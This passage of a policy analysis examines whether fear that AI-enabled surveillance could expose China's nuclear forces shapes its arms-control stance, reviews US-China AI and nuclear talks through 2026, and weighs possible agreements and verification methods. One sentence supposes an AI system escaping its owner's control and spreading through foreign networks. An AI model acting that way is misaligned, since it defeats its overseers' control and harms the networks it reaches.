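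Most of the public evidence does little to show whether ambition or fear drives China's programmes, as a rough calculation illustrates. Suppose an observer initially thinks it equally likely that China is purely ambitious or purely fearful. Suppose also that an ambitious China would have a 95 per cent chance of working on drone swarms, and a fearful one an 80 per cent chance, because it would still have to fight conventional wars. Learning that China does work on swarms would raise the observer's probability that it is ambitious from 50 to only 54 per cent.

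Evidence of AI-designed decoys for nuclear launchers would be much more informative. Suppose China had an 80 per cent chance of developing them if it were driven by fear, but only a 20 per cent chance if it were driven by ambition. Proof that they existed would then raise the probability that fear was the motive from 50 to 80 per cent. But if outsiders would discover only one such programme in twenty, finding nothing would lower that probability only from 50 to about 49 per cent. These numbers are invented and real motives are mixed, but anyone reading Chinese contracts today is in roughly this position. The contracts are full of projects that either motive would explain, and contain almost no information about the projects that would distinguish between the two.

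If China became convinced that the United States could never find its hidden missiles, the PLA would presumably still want drone swarms, automated warehouses and software for tracking ships. It would still hunt submarines around Taiwan, though perhaps with less effort where its own missile submarines patrol. It would have less reason to rush AI into early warning, or to study how American software recognises a launcher. By this test, the fear explains only a limited group of programmes, but they could matter more than their cost suggests because they affect how quickly China might use nuclear weapons.

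### Defensive programmes that threaten others

Even if every Chinese programme were defensive, some could still make the United States less safe and provoke a response. Ding and Jiang acknowledge this security dilemma. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the severity of such a dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether states can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones.

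The worst case is when attack has the advantage and states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Each state then has to arm against the other, and in a crisis it may be tempted to strike first. If defence has the advantage, states can protect themselves without frightening each other so badly, even when they cannot tell the weapons apart. If they can tell them apart, a peaceful state can show that it is peaceful by buying only defensive weapons, and an aggressive one reveals itself by buying offensive weapons.

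Nuclear weapons complicate the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, because they protect a country mainly by threatening retaliation. Jervis concluded that missile submarines are close to defensive weapons, since they can survive an attack and punish the attacker. A system that hunts missile submarines is offensive, even if its owner sees it as protection, because it threatens the other side's ability to retaliate.

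Jervis's second question is hard to answer for AI. A bunker cannot be used to invade another country, but a program that finds vehicles in photographs can be used on photographs of any country. The table lists some possible uses of systems like those the PLA is studying.

| System | How it could protect China's second strike | How it could threaten others |
|---|---|---|
| AI sonar near Chinese bases | Detects submarines waiting to follow Chinese ones | Helps sink American submarines in a war over Taiwan |
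| Worldwide submarine tracking | Gives earlier notice of American attack submarines | Could expose American missile submarines |
| Recognition of vehicles from space | Lets China test its own camouflage | Finds missile launchers in Taiwan or Japan |
| Prediction of satellite orbits | Tells launcher crews when to hide | Helps weapons hit satellites |
| Faster nuclear warning and command | Lets China fire before it loses its missiles | Leaves less time to catch a false alarm |

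Submarines are one case in which the dilemma could reinforce itself. If China put better sensors around its missile submarines, the United States might send more attack submarines to follow them before they became too difficult to track. China would take this as proof that the Americans wanted to destroy its second strike, and would build still more sensors, some of them farther out. American planners would then worry about their own missile submarines. This could happen even if both governments wanted only their own safety.

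The right American response depends on which reading is correct. If China is mainly afraid, American restraint in searching for its missiles should reduce its interest in some of these programmes, and American pressure should increase it. If China is mainly ambitious, restraint would achieve little and might encourage it. On the mixed reading, restraint might reduce China's work on nuclear warning but not on drone swarms.

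The answer to Jervis's first question is more reassuring, at least for now, because hiding a missile launcher still seems easier than finding and destroying it. The United States and China are therefore probably not in his worst case. But governments act on what they believe. Jervis pointed out that European leaders in 1914 thought attackers had the advantage, although defenders actually did, and prepared for a short war that would reward whoever struck first. If Chinese leaders believe that AI favours the attacker, they may act as though it does, even if they are wrong.

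China has the same difficulty in judging American programmes. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would have an ordinary military reason to hunt conventionally armed DF-26 missiles, which can reach American bases in the Pacific. Software that could find a DF-26 launcher could probably be trained to find the larger launchers that carry China's intercontinental missiles. American officials might truthfully tell Beijing that they built the software for conventional war, but Beijing could not verify this.

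## What have China and the United States agreed or refused in nuclear and AI talks?

China and the United States have agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons and that their governments should talk about AI. In November 2026, they also agreed that they and Russia should hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. None of these commitments mentions using AI to find missiles or submarines. China still refuses to negotiate limits on its arsenal, and in public it has given reasons other than AI, mainly that the American and Russian arsenals are much larger.

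### The refusal to join three-way limits

China set conditions for joining arms reductions decades before its strategists began to worry about AI. In 1982 it told the United Nations that it would negotiate after the United States and the Soviet Union had cut their arsenals by half. It later dropped the figure and asked for deep cuts without saying how deep, which leaves Beijing free to decide when the cuts are sufficient.

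Donald Trump's first administration began pressing China in 2019 to join a three-way treaty with Russia. When American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna in June 2020, the Americans put Chinese flags in front of empty chairs. The next month Fu Cong, the head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, said China would be happy to join if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. Hu Gaochen estimated in 2021 that this would have required the United States to give up about 94 per cent of its warheads.

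Fu's refusal pointed to a real difficulty. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. China has perhaps 34 deployed, so the same ceiling would let it deploy about 45 times as many. A ceiling low enough to hold China at its present level would require the United States and Russia to take nearly all their warheads out of service. A freeze at present levels would avoid both problems but make the inequality permanent.

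### Talks with the Biden administration

President Joe Biden raised the issue of nuclear weapons with Xi Jinping at a video summit in November 2021. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to consider starting discussions on strategic stability. This was an American account rather than a joint statement, and the two governments held no formal arms control talks for another two years.

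China and the United States finally met in November 2023. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), China chose not to continue the talks, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. The Chinese foreign ministry announced the suspension in July 2024 and blamed Washington for it. But the United States was already selling arms to Taiwan when the two sides met in 2023, so the sales cannot be the whole explanation. American officials had complained that China gave no substantive response to their proposals at that meeting, which suggests that Beijing had little interest in the talks from the start.

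In 2024, China proposed that the nuclear powers negotiate a treaty on no first use. The United States did not take up the proposal. It keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first, partly to protect its allies. The treaty also would not have stopped the United States from destroying a Chinese launcher with a conventional missile that AI had helped to aim, which is one of the dangers Chinese authors describe.

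### The human control statement

Chinese and American officials held a first round of separate government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the meeting ended without a joint statement. Neither side's public account of the meeting mentioned using AI to find nuclear forces.

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. China had suspended nuclear talks with the United States four months earlier, so it was evidently willing to discuss some nuclear dangers while refusing to discuss its arsenal.

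The statement is a political promise with no means of checking it, and it covers only the final decision, not the AI that might inform it. A leader who had ten minutes to decide and approved the only option on the screen would still be keeping the promise, because a human made the decision.

The promise is even less useful against a disarming strike. It addresses the fear that a machine might start a nuclear war, but an American president could keep full control of the decision to attack and still rely on AI to find the targets and help win the war.

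Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse a broader commitment at a conference in Seoul. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the document on military AI, which called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" could cover software that PLA researchers want to develop to merge warning data. That may be why China preferred the narrower wording in Lima, though it could also have objected to other parts of the Seoul document.

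### New START expires

New START expired in February 2026 and nothing replaced it. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a paper from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says the two main obstacles to extending it were Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries that the US arsenal was too small now that China was building up its own. China's build-up therefore helped end a treaty that had limited the number of American warheads available for use against China.

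New START gave China some protection even though China was not a party to it. Its limit on deployed warheads made it harder for the United States to target China's silos and mobile launchers while keeping enough warheads for Russia. The United States is now free to load more warheads from storage. But the treaty never limited satellites, software, interceptors or conventional missiles, so extending it would not have made Chinese launchers any harder to find.

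Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and made more progress on AI than on nuclear weapons. Trump wants "a new, improved and modernized" agreement that includes China, according to the Associated Press article *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*.

### The Beijing and Washington summits

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) records an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Specialists normally use "strategic stability" to refer to nuclear weapons, but here it described the relationship as a whole. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the summit and finds that they meant different things by the phrase. The White House used it to introduce a set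 of practical deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine. The White House's wording does not commit the United States to leaving China able to retaliate, a commitment Chinese strategists have long wanted.

The governments also agreed in May to a new round of talks on AI safety. Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai welcomed this as a more pragmatic framework for discussing AI, but DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* was less certain about what the new channels would achieve. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the governments had announced few details by July. Chow writes that official concern had grown in both countries after April, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. This concern is a more immediate reason for the talks than concerns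 about missile launchers.

The first AI session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the public face of the talks on the American side. ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026) described an American proposal for each side to notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Trade and finance officials can set up such a system, but they probably lack the authority to discuss how the American military looks for Chinese missiles.

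Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list of results, says that the two sides agreed to establish an AI dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House text, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical but uses "super intelligence" instead of "AI", a term Trump dislikes. Neither passage defines an incident. Presumably the term would cover an AI system that escaped its owner's control and spread through foreign networks, but not a secret programme that worked as intended and found a Chinese launcher.

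The Chinese list mentions nuclear weapons only in connection with Iran's promise not to build them. Xinhua adds that the American and Chinese militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so it was not yet finished in September. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the military dialogue and working-level contacts as an attempt to make the relationship less dependent on the two leaders.

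The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported on 11 November that Bessent had said China and the United States were still building the AI channel.

### Quiet nuclear talks in the autumn

Nuclear officials had meanwhile quietly begun talking again. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* in September that they had been holding talks with China about its growing arsenal and an alleged nuclear test. The United States accuses China of setting off an explosion equal to ten tons of TNT in June 2020.

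CNN reported in October that the two governments had discussed visits to each other's test sites, and that China had proposed visits to nuclear weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that China had made no such proposal. Such visits could help settle an argument about testing, but China would not learn from them how well American satellites can track its launchers.

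Officials from the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also met in New York in the week of 5 October. The five have held such consultations occasionally since 2010 to explain their nuclear doctrines to one another. Someone may have raised AI, but none of the five governments has said publicly what they discussed.

### The Shenzhen declaration

Xi hosted Trump and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 for the first summit of the three countries' leaders. *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Trump's stated goal was denuclearisation.

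The official text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers nuclear weapons in the last of its four short points, after reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and criticism of the International Criminal Court. The leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a statement Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985 and the five recognised nuclear powers repeated in January 2022. The leaders also declared that the three countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

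That dialogue is the new part, and it commits China more firmly than Sullivan's announcement in 2021 did, because it appears in a joint text that Chinese state media published. But the text gives no date, agenda or level of official for the dialogue, and it does not mention AI, missile defence or limits on any arsenal. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin admitted the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi said officials would keep coordinating after the summit. Trump said he and Xi had agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, but he did not say what they would be.

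China's position on limits may have softened slightly. In remarks released before the meeting, Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons but, as the Arms Control Association pointed out, did not repeat that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China negotiates. But that morning Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. If Trump described the offer correctly, China still wants American cuts first but has specified their size. Such a cut would take the American military stockpile from about 3,700 warheads to 1,700, still nearly three times China's total. Trump called deep reductions "a hard thing to do".

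As of early December, the nuclear dialogue had no public date. Trump and Xi planned to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Florida.

### How much of the fear do these agreements cover?

Chinese authors worry about several things AI could do. The table lists each with the closest public commitment the two governments have made.

| What Chinese authors fear | Closest commitment | What it leaves out |
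|---|---|---|
| AI finds launchers and submarines | None | All surveillance of nuclear forces |
| Conventional weapons destroy nuclear ones | Promise of a memorandum on military crisis communication | Any limit on the weapons or their targets |
| AI-aided cyberattacks cut off nuclear command | Channel for AI incidents, still being built in November | Secret attacks, which an attacker would not report |
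| AI improves missile defence | None | Interceptors and the sensors that guide them |
| Leaders have less time to decide | Human control statement of 2024 | Software that sorts warnings or suggests a response |

China and the United States have made the most progress on dangers they share, such as a machine launching a missile by mistake or an AI system damaging networks in both countries. They have made less progress on surveillance because the United States believes it benefits from knowing where Chinese missiles are. It would give up that advantage by limiting its surveillance, and China has offered little in return.

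### Did the fear change China's position?

The fear that AI could undermine its second strike gives China a sound reason to reject a treaty that limits only the number of weapons. Suppose, with invented figures, that about 13 of its 132 mobile intercontinental launchers, or a tenth, would survive an attack today. If AI halved the survival rate, China would need 264 launchers for 13 to survive. A treaty that held it to 132 would leave it with about seven, while the United States could keep improving its sensors.

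Inspections would be a further problem. New START required each side to tell the other how many missiles it had and where it based them, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. China was secretive long before AI, but AI makes openness riskier because confirmed pictures and locations of real launchers are what an engineer would want for training software to recognise them.

It is doubtful that fear of AI caused China's refusal to negotiate. When China rejected three-way limits with the United States and Russia in 2019 and 2020, the first Chinese warnings about AI and nuclear forces were very recent, and China gave the same reason it had given for decades, that its arsenal was much smaller. Reuters reports that China still makes this argument. The difference in size explains why China rejects reductions, but not why it refuses to talk, since Chinese officials were willing to meet in November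 2023, when the gap was nearly as wide.

The dispute over Taiwan explains the timing of the 2024 suspension of talks better than it explains China's refusal of limits, which China has maintained whether or not relations over Taiwan were especially bad. In December 2025 the United States announced an arms package for Taiwan worth about $11 billion, the largest ever, and Beijing still hosted Trump five months later. Chinese leaders seem to treat arms sales as a reason to stop talking when they see little to gain from the talks.

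China's objection to missile defence is the closest of its stated objections to the fear about AI. In January 2025 Trump ordered a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome. The order also asked for ways to defeat missiles before launch, which would require the United States to find the launchers first. China and Russia criticised this part of the plan in a joint statement that May. They objected to attacks on missiles before launch, not to AI as such, but a Chinese planner would probably see the two as parts of one problem. The Arms Control Association's *How Can the U.S. Engage China in Arms Control?* (2026), which presents a Chinese perspective, complains that Washington "never took Chinese concerns seriously", and the same planner might well agree.

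The evidence that fear has made Beijing more willing to talk is weaker. China accepted the human control statement while it was refusing other nuclear talks, and Perry World House suggests that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons together may be easier to reach than agreements on either subject alone. But the statement did not require China to reveal or give up anything. The AI talks of 2026 followed alarm about cyberattacks and took place during a general improvement in relations that also produced tariff cuts.

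No public account of the 2026 talks records Chinese negotiators asking the United States to limit how it searches for mobile missiles and submarines. One would expect such a request if the fear that AI could undermine China's second strike were driving its diplomacy. The negotiators may have asked in private, although doing so would mean telling the Americans which of their methods worry China most.

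## What kind of agreement would answer the fear?

To answer the fear, an agreement would have to leave China confident that enough of its missiles, submarines and command systems could survive a first strike. The 2024 promise that humans will control nuclear decisions does not do that, because an American president could keep that promise and still attack launchers that AI had found.

The promise is popular partly because governments give up so little by making it. Perry World House (2026) notes that governments find it relatively easy to disavow algorithms that launch nuclear weapons on their own, though they have not formally renounced them. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), calls human control "necessary" but "insufficient", and complains that the nuclear powers have had no sustained discussion of how to put it into practice.

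Tong Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, sees "little foreseeable prospect" of immediate arms control agreements. He puts more hope in targeted steps on transparency, signalling and restraint. Most current proposals are for smaller steps like these, and the ones that are easier to agree on tend to do the least for survivability.

### Why a ban on missile-hunting AI would be hard to check

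A treaty against using AI to search for nuclear forces would answer the fear most directly, but it would be hard to verify. Arms control treaties have mostly limited things that satellites and inspectors can count, such as silos, submarines and bombers. An engineer can copy software in minutes and run it in any large data centre. Even if an inspector established that a program could not recognise a DF-41 launcher, it might be able to a week later, after more training.

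The United States could not give up the satellites and software either. The same satellites photograph crops, ports and shipping, and American commanders would want the same software to find conventionally armed missiles in a war over Taiwan. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) acknowledges that limits on AI are hard to verify and recommends that countries also limit themselves. Such limits could prevent accidents, but an American limit would not reassure Beijing if it were secret.

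Some of the hardware is easier to monitor. A radar satellite has to send out pulses, and receivers on the ground can record at least some of them, so China could partly check an American promise not to use vehicle-tracking radar over certain regions. China could not check where a camera was pointed, because a camera sends nothing out. The American military could also still buy radar images from private companies. The promise would still cover radar, the sensor that matters most at night and under cloud.

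Perry World House is more hopeful about agreements on AI in general. It argues that militaries absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would cover capabilities that keep changing for years rather than months. Because much of the technology is commercial, the standards for testing it are already partly public, and governments could refer to them without exposing classified programmes. Those standards would help with an agreement on testing early warning software, but they are less useful for missile hunting, where performance depends on secret sensors and images.

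### Acknowledging mutual vulnerability

Several experts want the United States to state publicly that it cannot escape Chinese nuclear retaliation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China’s New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* calls mutual vulnerability "a fact anyway" and predicts a tit-for-tat arms race if Washington keeps refusing to admit it. Zhao (2022), in *Why the United States Should Discuss Mutual Nuclear Vulnerability with China*, worried that China might otherwise feel compelled to build forces for managing escalation as well as for retaliating. George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment wants to define mutual vulnerability more broadly, so that it covers conventional wars that turn nuclear and the entanglement of conventional, cyber and nuclear systems. He also wants both governments to follow the declaration with steps to build confidence in it.

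A declaration would be valuable for its political effects, though it would not protect any launchers. A president who had accepted vulnerability would find it harder to ask Congress for weapons meant to escape it, and Chinese officials who wanted a smaller arsenal could cite the declaration to support their case.

China could check the declaration against American budgets and deployments. If spending on interceptors and submarine hunting kept growing, Beijing would have reason to doubt it. One interpretation Li Bin gives in the Brookings essay is that the Americans who attend nuclear dialogues often favour strategic stability but cannot stop their government from abandoning it when it plans weapons. A later president could also quickly withdraw the declaration. The strongest resistance would come from Americans who want to keep damage limitation as a goal and from those who worry about allies.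 Pacific Forum (2022), a research institute in Hawaii, devoted a volume to the question and included an Australian view.

### Leaving nuclear command alone

Jiang Tianjiao, who with Ding Yi wrote the fullest Chinese account of the fear, has also proposed safeguards. He and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution published separate recommendations in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026). Both take part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed their ideas.

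Sisson wants only humans to be authorized to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or most important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same term for very different levels of automation.

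These rules restrict machines that act alone, but a general could still order the attack. In AsiaOne's account, Jiang proposes no limit on searching for launchers or submarines, although he and Ding had argued that American AI could expose both. He may think Washington would never accept such a limit.

A pledge by each government not to attack or interfere with the other's NC3 at all would do more for survivability, because missiles that survive an attack are useless if no order reaches them. Li calls this restraint a shared interest, since a cyberattack on nuclear command could lead to an accidental launch. Kimball writes that India has already attacked nuclear weapons-related infrastructure, during its 2025 war with Pakistan.

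In peacetime neither government could tell whether the other was keeping the pledge. China would first have to find any program a spy had planted, and even then it might struggle to tell whether the program was there to read messages or to block them. Compliance would be easier to judge in a war, because a missile strike on a command bunker is hard to hide.

American planners would object that some Chinese satellites and networks probably carry both nuclear and conventional orders, and that sparing them would also protect China's conventional forces. China could put the two kinds of orders on separate systems, but that would show the Americans which systems to attack if they ever broke the pledge. CNAS (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends using AI to make American cyber and space systems more resilient, so that an opponent gains less by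 attacking them. China could do the same with its own systems. This approach avoids some of the problems with a pledge because it does not depend on a promise.

### Leaving missile submarines alone

In the 1980s the Soviet Union proposed sanctuaries where neither side would hunt the other's missile submarines. The United States could offer China a similar arrangement in the Bohai Sea and the northern Yellow Sea, or it could promise not to follow Chinese missile submarines out of port in peacetime. Li's condition for asymmetric strategic stability is that the United States give up damage limitation against China. He counts submarine tracking as part of damage limitation, so his condition implies a similar restraint.

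The promise about ports would probably help more. Stefanick thought the current submarines could survive for months near home, but only if the Americans had not followed them from the start. The promise would limit the movements of American submarines, which is more practical than limiting the software that interprets their sonar.

China would have to check the promise with its own sensors. If those sensors had a 20 per cent chance of detecting a follower on each patrol, and the Americans followed ten patrols in a row, China would have an 89 per cent chance of catching them at least once. If they followed only two, the chance would be 36 per cent. Such checks would therefore work best against constant trailing, which is what would threaten the whole fleet.

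The US Navy would dislike either version. Its crews may not be able to tell a missile submarine from an attack submarine by sound, so they might have to let both go, and in a war over Taiwan the attack submarines would be hunting American ships. The Americans would give up less with the Bohai sanctuary because they would find it hard to operate there anyway. For China, the disadvantage of a sanctuary is that an attacker would know where to look if the agreement collapsed.

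### A ceiling on missile defence

Chinese experts have complained about missile defence for longer than about any other part of the problem, and interceptors are easier to count than algorithms. Tong Zhao (2020) examined the dispute in a report for the Carnegie Endowment, and a second Carnegie publication from that year proposes a trade. The United States would study how to design and deploy its defences so that they weaken China's deterrent less, and would publish declassified parts of the studies for Chinese experts to examine. In return, China would reveal more about its plans and the size of its arsenal.

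The proposal pays particular attention to interceptors that hit a missile while its motor is still burning, before it can release decoys. Short-range interceptors on ships or aircraft near North Korea could reach North Korean missiles in those few minutes but not missiles rising from deep inside China, so their location could partly reassure China. Interceptors in orbit, which are part of the plan for Golden Dome, would not offer this reassurance because they pass over both countries.

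A firm ceiling on American interceptors would go further. If the United States fired four interceptors at each warhead, as Li and Wu assume, 64 interceptors could engage 16 warheads. If China assumed that all 16 would be destroyed and wanted ten others to get through, it would need 26 warheads to survive a first strike. If only a tenth of its launchers survived and each carried one warhead, it would need 260 launchers. It would then need another 250 launchers for every 100 interceptors the United States added. A ceiling would prevent that growth, but it would not protect China from better American sensors. If those sensors helped reduce the share of launchers that survived to a twentieth, China would need 520 launchers even with interceptors capped at 64.

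Satellites can count interceptor silos in Alaska and California. Interceptors on ships are harder to count, because the same launch tubes also hold anti-aircraft and cruise missiles. The political obstacle is larger. For years American officials answered Chinese complaints by saying that homeland missile defence was not directed at China, but Guo Xiaobing, whom Li cites, notes that Golden Dome is the first such system the United States has openly aimed at rivals of comparable power.

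An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, argued for putting missile defence on the agenda anyway. It said American threats to outspend China had only strengthened the Chinese belief that arms control was a trap. A ceiling on missile defences would probably reassure China more than any other proposal, but an American president who had promised to protect the whole country from missiles would have to abandon much of that plan.

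### Notifications and hotlines

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the AI dialogue and incident channel agreed in September as confidence-building measures. Such voluntary, non-binding measures make rivals slightly more transparent to each other and give them a way to talk, which may stop an accident from turning into a war. Lonergan points out that the new arrangements do not restrain AI, change the balance of AI power, or include any means of enforcement.

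They could still help with false alarms and misread cyberattacks. Jiang proposes a separate military hotline because one country's defensive AI might automatically respond to suspicious network activity, and the other country might mistake this for an attack and retaliate. The countries could use the hotline to establish that the first response was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

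But someone has to answer the hotline. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, recalls that Chinese officials refused American calls over the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has decided how to respond, "which may take days if not longer". Leaders deciding whether to launch on warning might have ten minutes. The hotline would therefore be useful only if Beijing let a duty officer speak before the leadership had decided, and Xi may be reluctant to allow that.

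Advance notice of missile tests does not have this weakness, because officials send it when nothing has gone wrong. Rodgers and colleagues called for the US and China to agree to give such notice after the July 2026 submarine test, and China has had a similar agreement with Russia since 2009. Each country can check the notices against its own early warning satellites. A notice makes an officer less likely to mistake a test for an attack, and that danger is growing as China moves towards launching on warning. It does not help hide launchers, which is probably why hardly anyone objects to it.

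### Talks between experts

Kimball wants technical talks on automatic "firebreaks", software rules inside command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear escalation. CNAS (2026) considers military AI the most workable subject for talks between the two countries, but warns that talks can at best keep AI from setting off a crisis. Similar talks could also cover the use of AI to find missiles, which neither proposal addresses. Engineers from both countries could test public image-recognition software on public satellite pictures with invented launchers added.

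Such work might correct errors, though it would not make a launcher safer. Some Chinese authors overestimate what American AI can do, and an experiment they had helped design would persuade them more than an American assurance would. The experiment would reveal little about classified sensors, and anyone who brought a good decoy to it would reveal the decoy to the other side, so security services in both countries would have reason to be nervous.

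Li's essay suggests another difficulty. He divides Chinese experts into two schools. The narrow school, to which he belongs, treats strategic stability as a matter of incentives to strike first or build more weapons. The broad school treats it as the stability of the whole relationship, and has more influence among people who practise foreign policy. Its members believe nuclear questions can't be settled by discussing nuclear weapons alone, so talks about sensors may expand to include Taiwan.

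Zhao likewise found in 2024 that Chinese officials wanted the two countries to stabilise their political relationship before taking on nuclear issues. But Acton, Zhao and Li had argued in *Reducing the Risks of Nuclear Entanglement* (2018) that governments should not wait for better relations before trying to manage new technologies. The 2026 improvement in relations weakens the Chinese argument for delay, at least while it lasts.

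The two countries' bureaucracies are also poorly matched for talks. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department is formally responsible for AI and also handles nuclear weapons and missiles. The United States divides responsibility for AI among several agencies, and the Treasury has led the public side of the 2026 talks. China could easily send someone who knows about both AI and nuclear weapons, but it may not want to. Tsinghua CISS suggests starting the renewed dialogue with misuse by terrorists and other non-state actors, where it sees the clearest opportunity for early cooperation.

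### Counting missiles without finding them

American officials mostly want to know how many weapons China has and how many it plans to build. Hui Zhang (2026), in *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen*, saw the November summit as a chance to start arms control among China, the United States and Russia, and any such treaty would need a count. A count would reassure the United States, but the inspections needed to verify it could help an attacker find the weapons that China protects by hiding them.

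Disclosing how many missiles China has is less dangerous than disclosing where they are. When China had about twenty long-range missiles, an attacker that had found twenty could have used an announced total to confirm that it had found them all. Today, an attacker that had found 110 of 132 mobile launchers would learn from an honest total that 22 were still missing, and might be more cautious. This supports the Carnegie Endowment's argument that China's survivability depends less on secrecy about exact numbers now that its forces are more varied and mobile. If American sensors could one day find every launcher, an attacker could again use the total to confirm that none were missing.

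The 1991 START treaty shows how two governments that distrust each other can count mobile missiles. In normal times, Moscow had to keep its road-mobile launchers in base areas of at most five square km, with no more than ten launchers in each. They could leave for exercises within a deployment area of up to 125,000 square km. Up to seven times a year, the United States could ask to see the launchers at certain bases. Moscow then had 12 hours to open the garage roofs and put the launchers where American satellites could count them. One request could cover no more than a tenth of the mobile launchers, so the United States could not require most of the force to be at its bases at a time it chose. In a crisis, Moscow could disperse all its mobile launchers and suspend the checks.

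Knowing a deployment area of that size would not help an attacker much. Given Li's figures for Chinese road density and the reach of one warhead, an attacker would need about 3,700 warheads, the entire American military stockpile, to cover all the roads in 125,000 square km. The treaty also generally prohibited concealment that interfered with verification, but made an exception for cover and concealment at missile bases and in deployment areas. China would want the same exception.

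Researchers can already find the Chinese garrisons in commercial images, so declaring them would reveal little. Displaying the launchers would be riskier than it was in 1991, because American engineers could train recognition software on the radar and infrared images. China might insist on showing the launchers under identical covers and having inspectors lift a few of the covers at random.

Other methods would not require overhead pictures. From 1988 until 2009, American inspectors lived next to a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left through the gate. They could count new missiles without following them to their bases. A similar arrangement in China would limit future growth, but it would not show how many missiles China had already built.

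Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States developed a "buddy tag" for mobile missiles around the end of the Cold War. Each country gets one tamper-proof tag for every launcher the treaty allows it, and keeps a tag near each launcher, unattached. Inspectors pick a site at short notice, and the host has to produce a tag for every launcher there. A motion sensor in each tag shows whether someone has just brought it in from elsewhere. If China had 132 tags but 150 launchers spread evenly among its bases, inspecting a site with 12 launchers would have about an 80 per cent chance of exposing the fraud. The inspectors would learn the positions of only those 12 launchers. They would not find launchers at a base China had never declared.

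Cryptography could cover some of what the tags miss. In 2019 Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed that a country hand over a complete but encrypted list of its warheads and their locations. The country could not alter the list afterwards, but it could unlock individual entries later. For mobile launchers, China might unlock only positions that were a month old. If an American satellite had seen a launcher somewhere that month, the Americans could ask for the matching entry, and a missing one would suggest cheating. But China would learn from the request what the satellite had seen, and American software could learn from a long series of old positions how launchers tend to move.

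### What Americans would object to

According to Zhao's 2026 paper, American officials present damage limitation as a rational goal that superior forces make possible. If war came, they would rather ten Chinese warheads landed than a hundred. American strategists also tend to expect that China, if it were losing a conventional war, would threaten nuclear escalation to make the United States back down. A president who believed the damage would be limited might resist that threat.

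The usual objection to damage limitation is that it defeats itself by leading China to build more warheads. If the United States can destroy 90 per cent of a force of 60 warheads, six survive. If it improves to 95 per cent while China grows to 200, ten survive, and Americans are worse off. A defender of damage limitation can answer that 20 of the 200 would have survived without the improvement. The objection holds only to the extent that American improvements caused China to build more. If Xi wanted a larger arsenal mainly for status or coercion, American restraint would have achieved little.

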